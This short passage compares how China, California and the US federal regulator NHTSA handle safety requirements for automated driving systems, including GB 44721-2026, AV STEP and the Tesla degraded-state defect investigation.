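China has gone further towards binding requirements for highly automated cars. Its standard GB 44721-2026, which takes effect in July 2027, requires manufacturers to have safety-assurance processes, sets performance requirements for responding to hazards and calls for third-party confirmatory tests, according to Digital Trends.

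The United States has no federal performance standard that requires an automated driving system to detect when it has reached its limits. California requires manufacturers to certify that their cars cannot drive autonomously outside the declared operational design domain (ODD). In January 2025, NHTSA proposed AV STEP, a voluntary national programme with independent assessments of participants' safety processes, but the proposal did not prescribe any method of detecting unfamiliar inputs.

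NHTSA can still act after the fact under safety-defect law. In the Tesla investigation, the alleged defect is the failure "to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately". If the agency established that this failure was a safety defect, Tesla would have to recall the cars, even though no federal rule had required it to build the warning system.
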